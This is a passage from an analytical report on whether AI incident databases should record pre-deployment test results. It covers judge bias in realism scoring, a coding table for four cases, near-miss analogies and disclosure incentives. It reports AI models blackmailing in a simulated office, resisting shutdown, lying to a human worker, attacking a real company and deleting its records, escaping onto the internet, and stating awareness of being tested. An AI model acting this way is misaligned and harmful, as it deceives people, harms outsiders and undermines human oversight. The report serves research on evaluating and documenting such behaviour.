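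A third method compares tests with real use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) showed a language model judge pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri test and one from a real session, and asked which was more realistic. The "realism win rate" is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the test. If the judge couldn't tell the two apart, the rate would be about 50 percent. For tests that tempted a model to cheat on a programming task, it was 4.6 percent. It rose to 32.8 percent when the auditor could copy real system prompts, tool definitions and code.

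Real materials helped much less when the scenario was unusual. In a test of resistance to shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0 percent, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3 percent.

The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also sometimes confidently classified real sessions as tests, and it rated those in which a user had asked for something harmful as the most likely to be tests. This bias is a serious problem for an incident database because the judge would rate the most harmful real cases as the least realistic. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) reduces the problem by including ten sessions with misbehavior among its 30 real ones, so that misbehavior alone doesn't indicate a test.

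Menon, a researcher in a mentoring program for AI safety, found two further faults in the realism win rate. First, the order of the transcripts affects the verdict. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, moving a test transcript from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points. With Claude Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. Showing each transcript in both positions corrects for this, but not for the second fault, which is that pairwise comparisons disagree with individual ratings. When the same judges rated transcripts one at a time, every test scored below every real conversation, which implies a win rate of zero. In Sonnet 4.5's pairwise comparisons, the tests had win rates of 28 to 45 percent.

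Even if an editor accurately scored a test as unrealistic, readers would not know whether its published rate was too high, too low or about right. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* cites a study of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges reduced measured sabotage to almost zero. Kissane and colleagues, however, found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated.

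Coders also need rules for recording what the model wrote about being tested. *Trilemma* (2026), which studies agents in a simulated workplace, gives its coders a list of false positives. For example, an agent that calls a decision "a test of my judgement", or suspects a colleague of testing it, does not count as having recognized an evaluation. A search for the word "test" would wrongly count both.

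A model's written statements are also weak evidence of what it believed. In one experiment after the 2026 intrusions, Anthropic researchers paused Claude Mythos 5's run at various points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers, and in 27 percent when the researchers described the question as a private note the operators would not read. Databases should therefore call the field "stated awareness", and editors should fill it with what the model wrote.

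### A worked record for four cases

Given these errors, a single realism score would be hard to defend in an incident database. Editors could instead record the facts that make a test more or less realistic, such as whether the people were real and which choices the model had. The source documents contain most of these facts.

The table illustrates this approach with four cases. The approach, which no database has adopted, combines existing ideas, including CSET's questions about deployment and testing and METR's distinction between elicited and unprompted behavior.

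| Field | GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA | Claude Opus 4 blackmail | o3 shutdown | Claude Opus 4.7 cybersecurity evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Alignment Research Center | Anthropic | Palisade Research | Anthropic, with Irregular |
| Release status | Unreleased | Unreleased | Released | Probably unreleased |
| Run setting | Connected to real systems | Simulation | Simulation | Meant as a simulation, but connected to real systems |
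| Elicitation | Testers gave the task and a false name; lie unprompted | Elicited | Elicited | Testers asked for hacking; attack on a real company unprompted |
| Parties | Real worker, fictional customer | All fictional | No one besides the model | Fictional target, real company |
| Available choices | Open, including an honest answer | Blackmail or accept replacement | Allow shutdown or work around it | Open, including stopping |
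| Stated awareness | Unknown | Unknown for these runs | Unknown | Wrote in all four runs that the target was real |
| Outside effect | Worker deceived into solving a CAPTCHA | None | None | Credentials and data taken, records deleted |
| Rate | One published episode, no rate | 84 percent, number of runs not given | About 90 of 100 runs; 2 of 100 with an instruction to comply | Four runs, total not given |

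The Opus 4.7 column shows why run setting may need two parts, one for what the testers intended and one for what happened. An editor would enter "simulation" after reading only the test's design, but "real systems" after reading only the news coverage. Both matter because the intended setting helps explain the model's behavior and the actual setting explains the harm.

Opus 4.7's release status at the time of its test runs is an inference. Anthropic reported in September that all four of its cases occurred in evaluations it regularly runs before release, but it gave no dates for the Opus 4.7 runs. Coding the status as "probably unreleased" gives readers more information than leaving the field blank, while still showing the uncertainty.

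Anthropic did not report how many times it ran the exercise that produced the four Opus 4.7 runs, so they could be nearly all of that exercise's runs or a small minority. Dividing four by the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched in July gives about 0.003 percent, but this understates the rate for the exercise. The 141,006 runs came from many different evaluations, and most of them never presented a real company with the same name as the fictional target.

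A coder could make a similar mistake with stated awareness in the blackmail case. Claude Opus 4 wrote that it was in an evaluation in 64.8 percent of runs, but this figure shouldn't be recorded with the 84 percent figure because it comes from a later version of the scenario in which researchers had asked the model to decide whether the situation was real.

Two coders would probably agree on who the tester was and whether the parties were real. They might well disagree about elicitation and available choices, because the entries above for those fields are short summaries of long prompts. For example, one coder could call GPT-4's lie unprompted because nobody asked for it, and another could call it partly elicited because the testers had supplied a false name. Nobody has measured how often coders would disagree. A study would need more than ten cases, a separate score for each field, and enough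 unreleased models and tests with real effects that a coder couldn't do well by always giving the most common answer.

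## Effects on incident counts and on disclosure

Filling in an incident record takes time, so editors need a reason to do it for tests that hurt nobody. The usual argument for recording these tests is an analogy with near-miss reporting in aviation and medicine.

### The case from near misses

Near misses are useful partly because they give a hospital many more cases to learn from than serious injuries alone. Barach and Small (2000), in *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, estimate that near misses are 3 to 300 times as frequent as events that cause harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm.

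The main American system for collecting such reports is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up in 1976 after an airline failed to share a report. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a United Airlines incident in October 1974 foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December, but the information had stayed inside United. ASRS takes voluntary reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others, and received 106,087 in 2023. After an alert about confusing taxiway markings in Los Angeles, the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway.

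OpenAI had an incident similar to United's in 2026. One of its agents escaped onto the internet in May, but OpenAI did not report the escape outside the company, so Hugging Face had no warning before the July intrusion.

A public archive also lets people connect events years apart. In UK AISI's 2026 test, agents sent deceptive emails to strangers. Anyone planning that test could have looked up GPT-4's lie to a TaskRabbit worker and asked what would stop a model from deceiving outsiders.

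Recording precursors prevents accidents only if somebody acts on the records. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Over roughly the previous three years, helicopters and commercial airplanes had come close to each other there 15,214 times. Michigan Public (2025) reported that in 85 of these cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. According to FlightGlobal, the head of the National Transportation Safety Board told reporters that the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) "could have used any time". The board ultimately concluded in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that the FAA had neither analyzed such data sufficiently nor acted in time.

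Organizations also learn from some near misses more readily than others. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes a study of airlines from 1990 to 2007, which found that they learned from near misses in recognized categories that had already caused accidents but tended not to learn from others. Resistance to shutdown is not an established cause of accidents, so a company could easily read about it and change nothing. This is a reason to name such behavior clearly in a database early, so that the category already exists when a real case occurs.

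### Where the comparison fails

Barach and Small define near misses as "indistinguishable from fully fledged adverse events in all but outcome". The helicopters near Washington meet that definition because they were flying real routes past real airliners. The blackmail test does not meet it because Anthropic staged the whole situation, so a run differs from a real case in almost everything except the wording of the threat.

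Near-miss reporting depends on the premise that near misses and harmful incidents have the same causes. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025) states this premise and concludes that an organization that removes the causes of one also prevents the other. Nobody knows whether this holds for contrived tests. If Claude Opus 4 threatened an engineer in a test because the prompt read like the opening of a drama, as Anthropic later suggested, a threat in a real office might have the same cause or a different one.

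The blackmail rate in a pre-deployment test doesn't show how often office agents blackmail people in actual use. Close calls in aviation are different because they happen during ordinary flights, so analysts can use them to help estimate the risk of a collision on those routes. A pre-deployment test is more like a flight simulator session, in which the instructor simulates an engine failure to see what the crew does, and the airline uses the result to improve its training.

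The aviation argument is much stronger for tests that reach outsiders. UK AISI's agents tried to attack real people and failed, which is a near miss in the ordinary sense. The escape at OpenAI in May was at least a real precursor, since no tester had staged it. Contrived tests need a different justification, which is that they can reveal a type of failure before it happens to anyone. One good description of the failure serves that purpose as well as many records would.

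### One test, many possible records

Suppose editors recorded the blackmail scenario as an incident anyway. Anthropic ran the version with both pressures 100 times on each of 16 models, which attempted blackmail in about 995 of the 1,600 runs. The editors could create one record for the whole study, one for each model, or one for each run that ended in blackmail.

The AI Incident Database added 148 incident IDs from May to July 2026, a pace of about 592 a year. Adding one record would raise that total to 593, and adding 16 would raise it to 608, both negligible increases. Adding one record per misbehaving run would raise it to 1,587, and more than 60 percent of the year's records would describe fictional victims. The total would also depend on how many runs the testers' budget allowed. If Anthropic had run each model 1,000 times, the same rate of misbehavior would have produced nearly 10,000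 records.

The choice affects a ranking of developers even more than the total.

| Developer | One record for the study | One record per model | One record per misbehaving run | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 7 | 474 | 68% |
| Google | 1 | 2 | 191 | 96% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 3 | 162 | 54% |
| xAI | 1 | 1 | 80 | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 1 | 79 | 79% |
| Alibaba | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9% |
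| Meta | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

If editors file the test as a single record, all seven developers tie, including Meta, whose Llama 4 Maverick never attempted blackmail with this prompt. A small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12 percent. If editors count the models that attempted blackmail, or the runs in which they did, Anthropic ranks first by a wide margin, largely because it tested seven of its own models and at most three from any other developer. By the share of runs with a blackmail attempt, Anthropic ranks fourth. Even these shares are a poor ranking of safety, because they average old models with new ones and the testers had tuned their prompts on two of the Claude models.

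The AI Incident Database has a category for repeated failures, called the variant. Its editors proposed it because AI systems can easily fail many people in the same way (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). A variant is a separate incident that involves the same system as a known incident, with similar causes and harms. Claude Opus 4's 96 threats have the same system and cause, so one would be the main incident and the other 95 would be its variants. A threat by GPT-4.1 comes from a different system and could only be a "related incident". This rule therefore gives each model one main record, or 15 in all if Llama 4 Maverick is left out.

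A variant must itself be an incident, and these runs harmed nobody. Anthropic mostly reports rates, so the study falls under Atherton and McGregor's rule for aggregate studies. Editors should therefore file it as an issue and add nothing to the incident total. This is consistent with Atherton and McGregor's advice on coordinated campaigns, which is not to create smaller incidents merely to multiply records.

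Atherton and McGregor also warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without "a defensible exposure denominator", a sound figure for how much each system was used. In an example from the Georgetown article, aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times in one month in Atlanta and 5 times in Memphis. But Memphis had only 16,433 interactions between aircraft, compared with 253,360 in Atlanta, so Memphis's rate was more than three times Atlanta's. The FAA similarly advises users of ASRS data that the reports are good for finding hazards but generally unsuitable for measuring trends.

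Contrived tests have an exact denominator, here 100 runs per model, which real incidents seldom have. Adding test results to counts of real incidents loses that denominator, which was the tests' one statistical advantage.

### Press attention and openness

Changing the unit of counting cannot correct for bias in which tests reach an editor. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and the blackmail test fits all three categories. A more worrying but duller result deep in a system card may never become a news story, and so may never be submitted.

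Differences in how much developers disclose similarly distort the record, as Anthropic's large share of METR's catalogue illustrates. A developer that published nothing would have the cleanest record. Developers can also add to one another's records, as nine of the 16 models in Anthropic's study belonged to other companies. Such testing is good research, but if every result were recorded as an incident, the company with the largest testing budget could add many incidents to its competitors' records.

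Careful work already mixes simulated and real harm. Wei and Heim begin their paper with a list of "high-profile cases of harm" involving general-purpose AI, which includes a $25.6 million scam, the accidental deletion of a company's code, and a demonstration that models are capable of blackmail and deception. Readers can follow the paper's citation to learn that the last item was an experiment, but they can't tell from a yearly total which incidents were experiments.

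### Does publicity discourage disclosure?

Critics of recording these tests also worry that developers who suffer for their candor will publish less. Goldman (2025) raised this concern in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, within days of the Claude Opus 4 system card. Headlines had said the model "will scheme", and Anthropic faced a backlash on social media, especially over the test in which the model reported its users to the authorities. Some people said the results made users distrust both the model and the company. Goldman thought other developers would likely become less forthcoming. Before the launch, Anthropic's Michael Gerstenhaber had predicted the opposite, describing a "race to the top" in which openness pressures other companies to be safer.

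The backlash can't have caused Goldman's examples of reticence, because they came before it. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model in March 2025, and in April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. If anything, these examples suggest that developers may publish late or not at all even without public embarrassment.

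Anthropic responded by publishing more. About a month after the system card, it released the 16-model study and the code, noting that the blackmail result had received widespread attention. It was careful to state near the top of the study that the people and organizations were fictional, and Fortune (2025) quoted the researchers' statement that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". Anthropic's later system cards continued to describe individual cases in detail.

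That is good evidence that bad publicity did not stop Anthropic from disclosing, but Anthropic presents openness as part of its mission and may be the developer one would least expect to stop. The evidence on OpenAI is mixed. It published a great deal about the Hugging Face intrusion, though only after Hugging Face had announced it, and did not disclose its agents' posts on the German wiki. It may have kept quiet about the posts because it feared headlines or because it judged the episode minor. Settling whether bad publicity reduces disclosure would require comparing several developers' system cards from before and after May 2025.

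The blackmail test apparently never received an incident record, so it is not evidence of whether an official *record* itself discourages disclosure. The intrusions are slightly more informative. By August 2026 the AI Incident Database had at least one incident based on an Anthropic test disclosure, and Anthropic still disclosed a fourth intrusion in September. However, METR was already reviewing the cases, which would have made silence awkward. A page in a specialist database probably adds little embarrassment after worldwide headlines.

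The evidence about legal risk is better. Wei and Heim report that people and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as reasons for not reporting. In one survey, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies also use exemptions. When state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification, some companies reported nothing even though the thieves had also taken the key. Wei and Heim add that firms afraid of litigation may deliberately keep fewer written records, which for an AI developer could mean writing up fewer tests.

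These findings are about lawsuits and penalties, and the AI Incident Database can neither sue companies nor penalize them. The findings would apply more directly if plaintiffs or regulators used the database's records against the companies that supplied the facts. Until then, the claim that recording test behavior deters disclosure is a reasonable conjecture with little evidence.

### Remedies and their costs

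One remedy is a separate collection for test results. Wei and Heim point out that only experts may be able to discover some hazards, so these may need a different reporting system from the one the public uses. Longpre et al. (2025), in *Position*, propose disclosure programs that protect outside researchers from legal action, and shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone it affects. They designed these for flaws in general-purpose AI, many of which transfer between companies' models. This approach would suit the blackmail scenario, because a single report could go to all seven developers and nobody would need to decide whether to count it as one incident or 995.

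According to the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, people who find a flaw tend to keep quiet, email one company or post about it on social media. A shared system would be better, but somebody has to pay for it, developers have to take part, and incident databases have to link to it.

A default filter would have fewer drawbacks. Editors would keep tests in the same database but leave them out of totals and ordinary searches unless a user asked for them. ASRS does something comparable. Its analysts categorize every report, but according to FAA's *Business Rules*, less than 20 percent enter the database. The AI Incident Database's issue category already keeps issues out of the incident count, and a visible label and a field for the run setting would provide most of what is still missing. However, the filter's accuracy would depend on how well editors coded the entries, and researchers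 who download the whole database could still easily count tests and incidents together.

Neither remedy reduces the number of submissions people must read. Hospitals receive thousands of incident reports a year, many about similar, lower-risk problems, while staff underreport the more dangerous ones. Seferian and colleagues cite studies in which only 32 to 65 percent of reports contained useful information about causes. An incident database that invited every test result could have similar problems.

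Confidential reporting is the remedy with the best record in aviation. NASA removes identifying details from ASRS reports, and the FAA generally may not use them for enforcement. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, provided that there was no crime or accident and no recent violation. But when the railroad regulator copied this approach, only 23 of 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing, given how fiercely they compete.

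Anonymity would also be harder to provide. A pilot's report is one of more than 100,000 a year, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so readers could often guess which company a report described. Removing enough detail to prevent such guesses would leave little to learn from. For contrived tests, confidential reporting would be less open than current practice, since developers already publish many of them. Confidentiality makes more sense for events that companies do not now disclose, such as an agent that gets onto the internet and is caught before it hurts anyone.

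Finally, a database could give **credit for voluntary disclosure**. The FAA treats a report to NASA as a sign of "a constructive attitude", and an incident database could at least show who made each case public. Readers of Anthropic's page would then see that many of its entries exist because Anthropic looked for the incidents. But a developer could publish dozens of trivial test failures and appear more candid than one that disclosed a single serious intrusion, so editors should show who disclosed each case without scoring developers on it.
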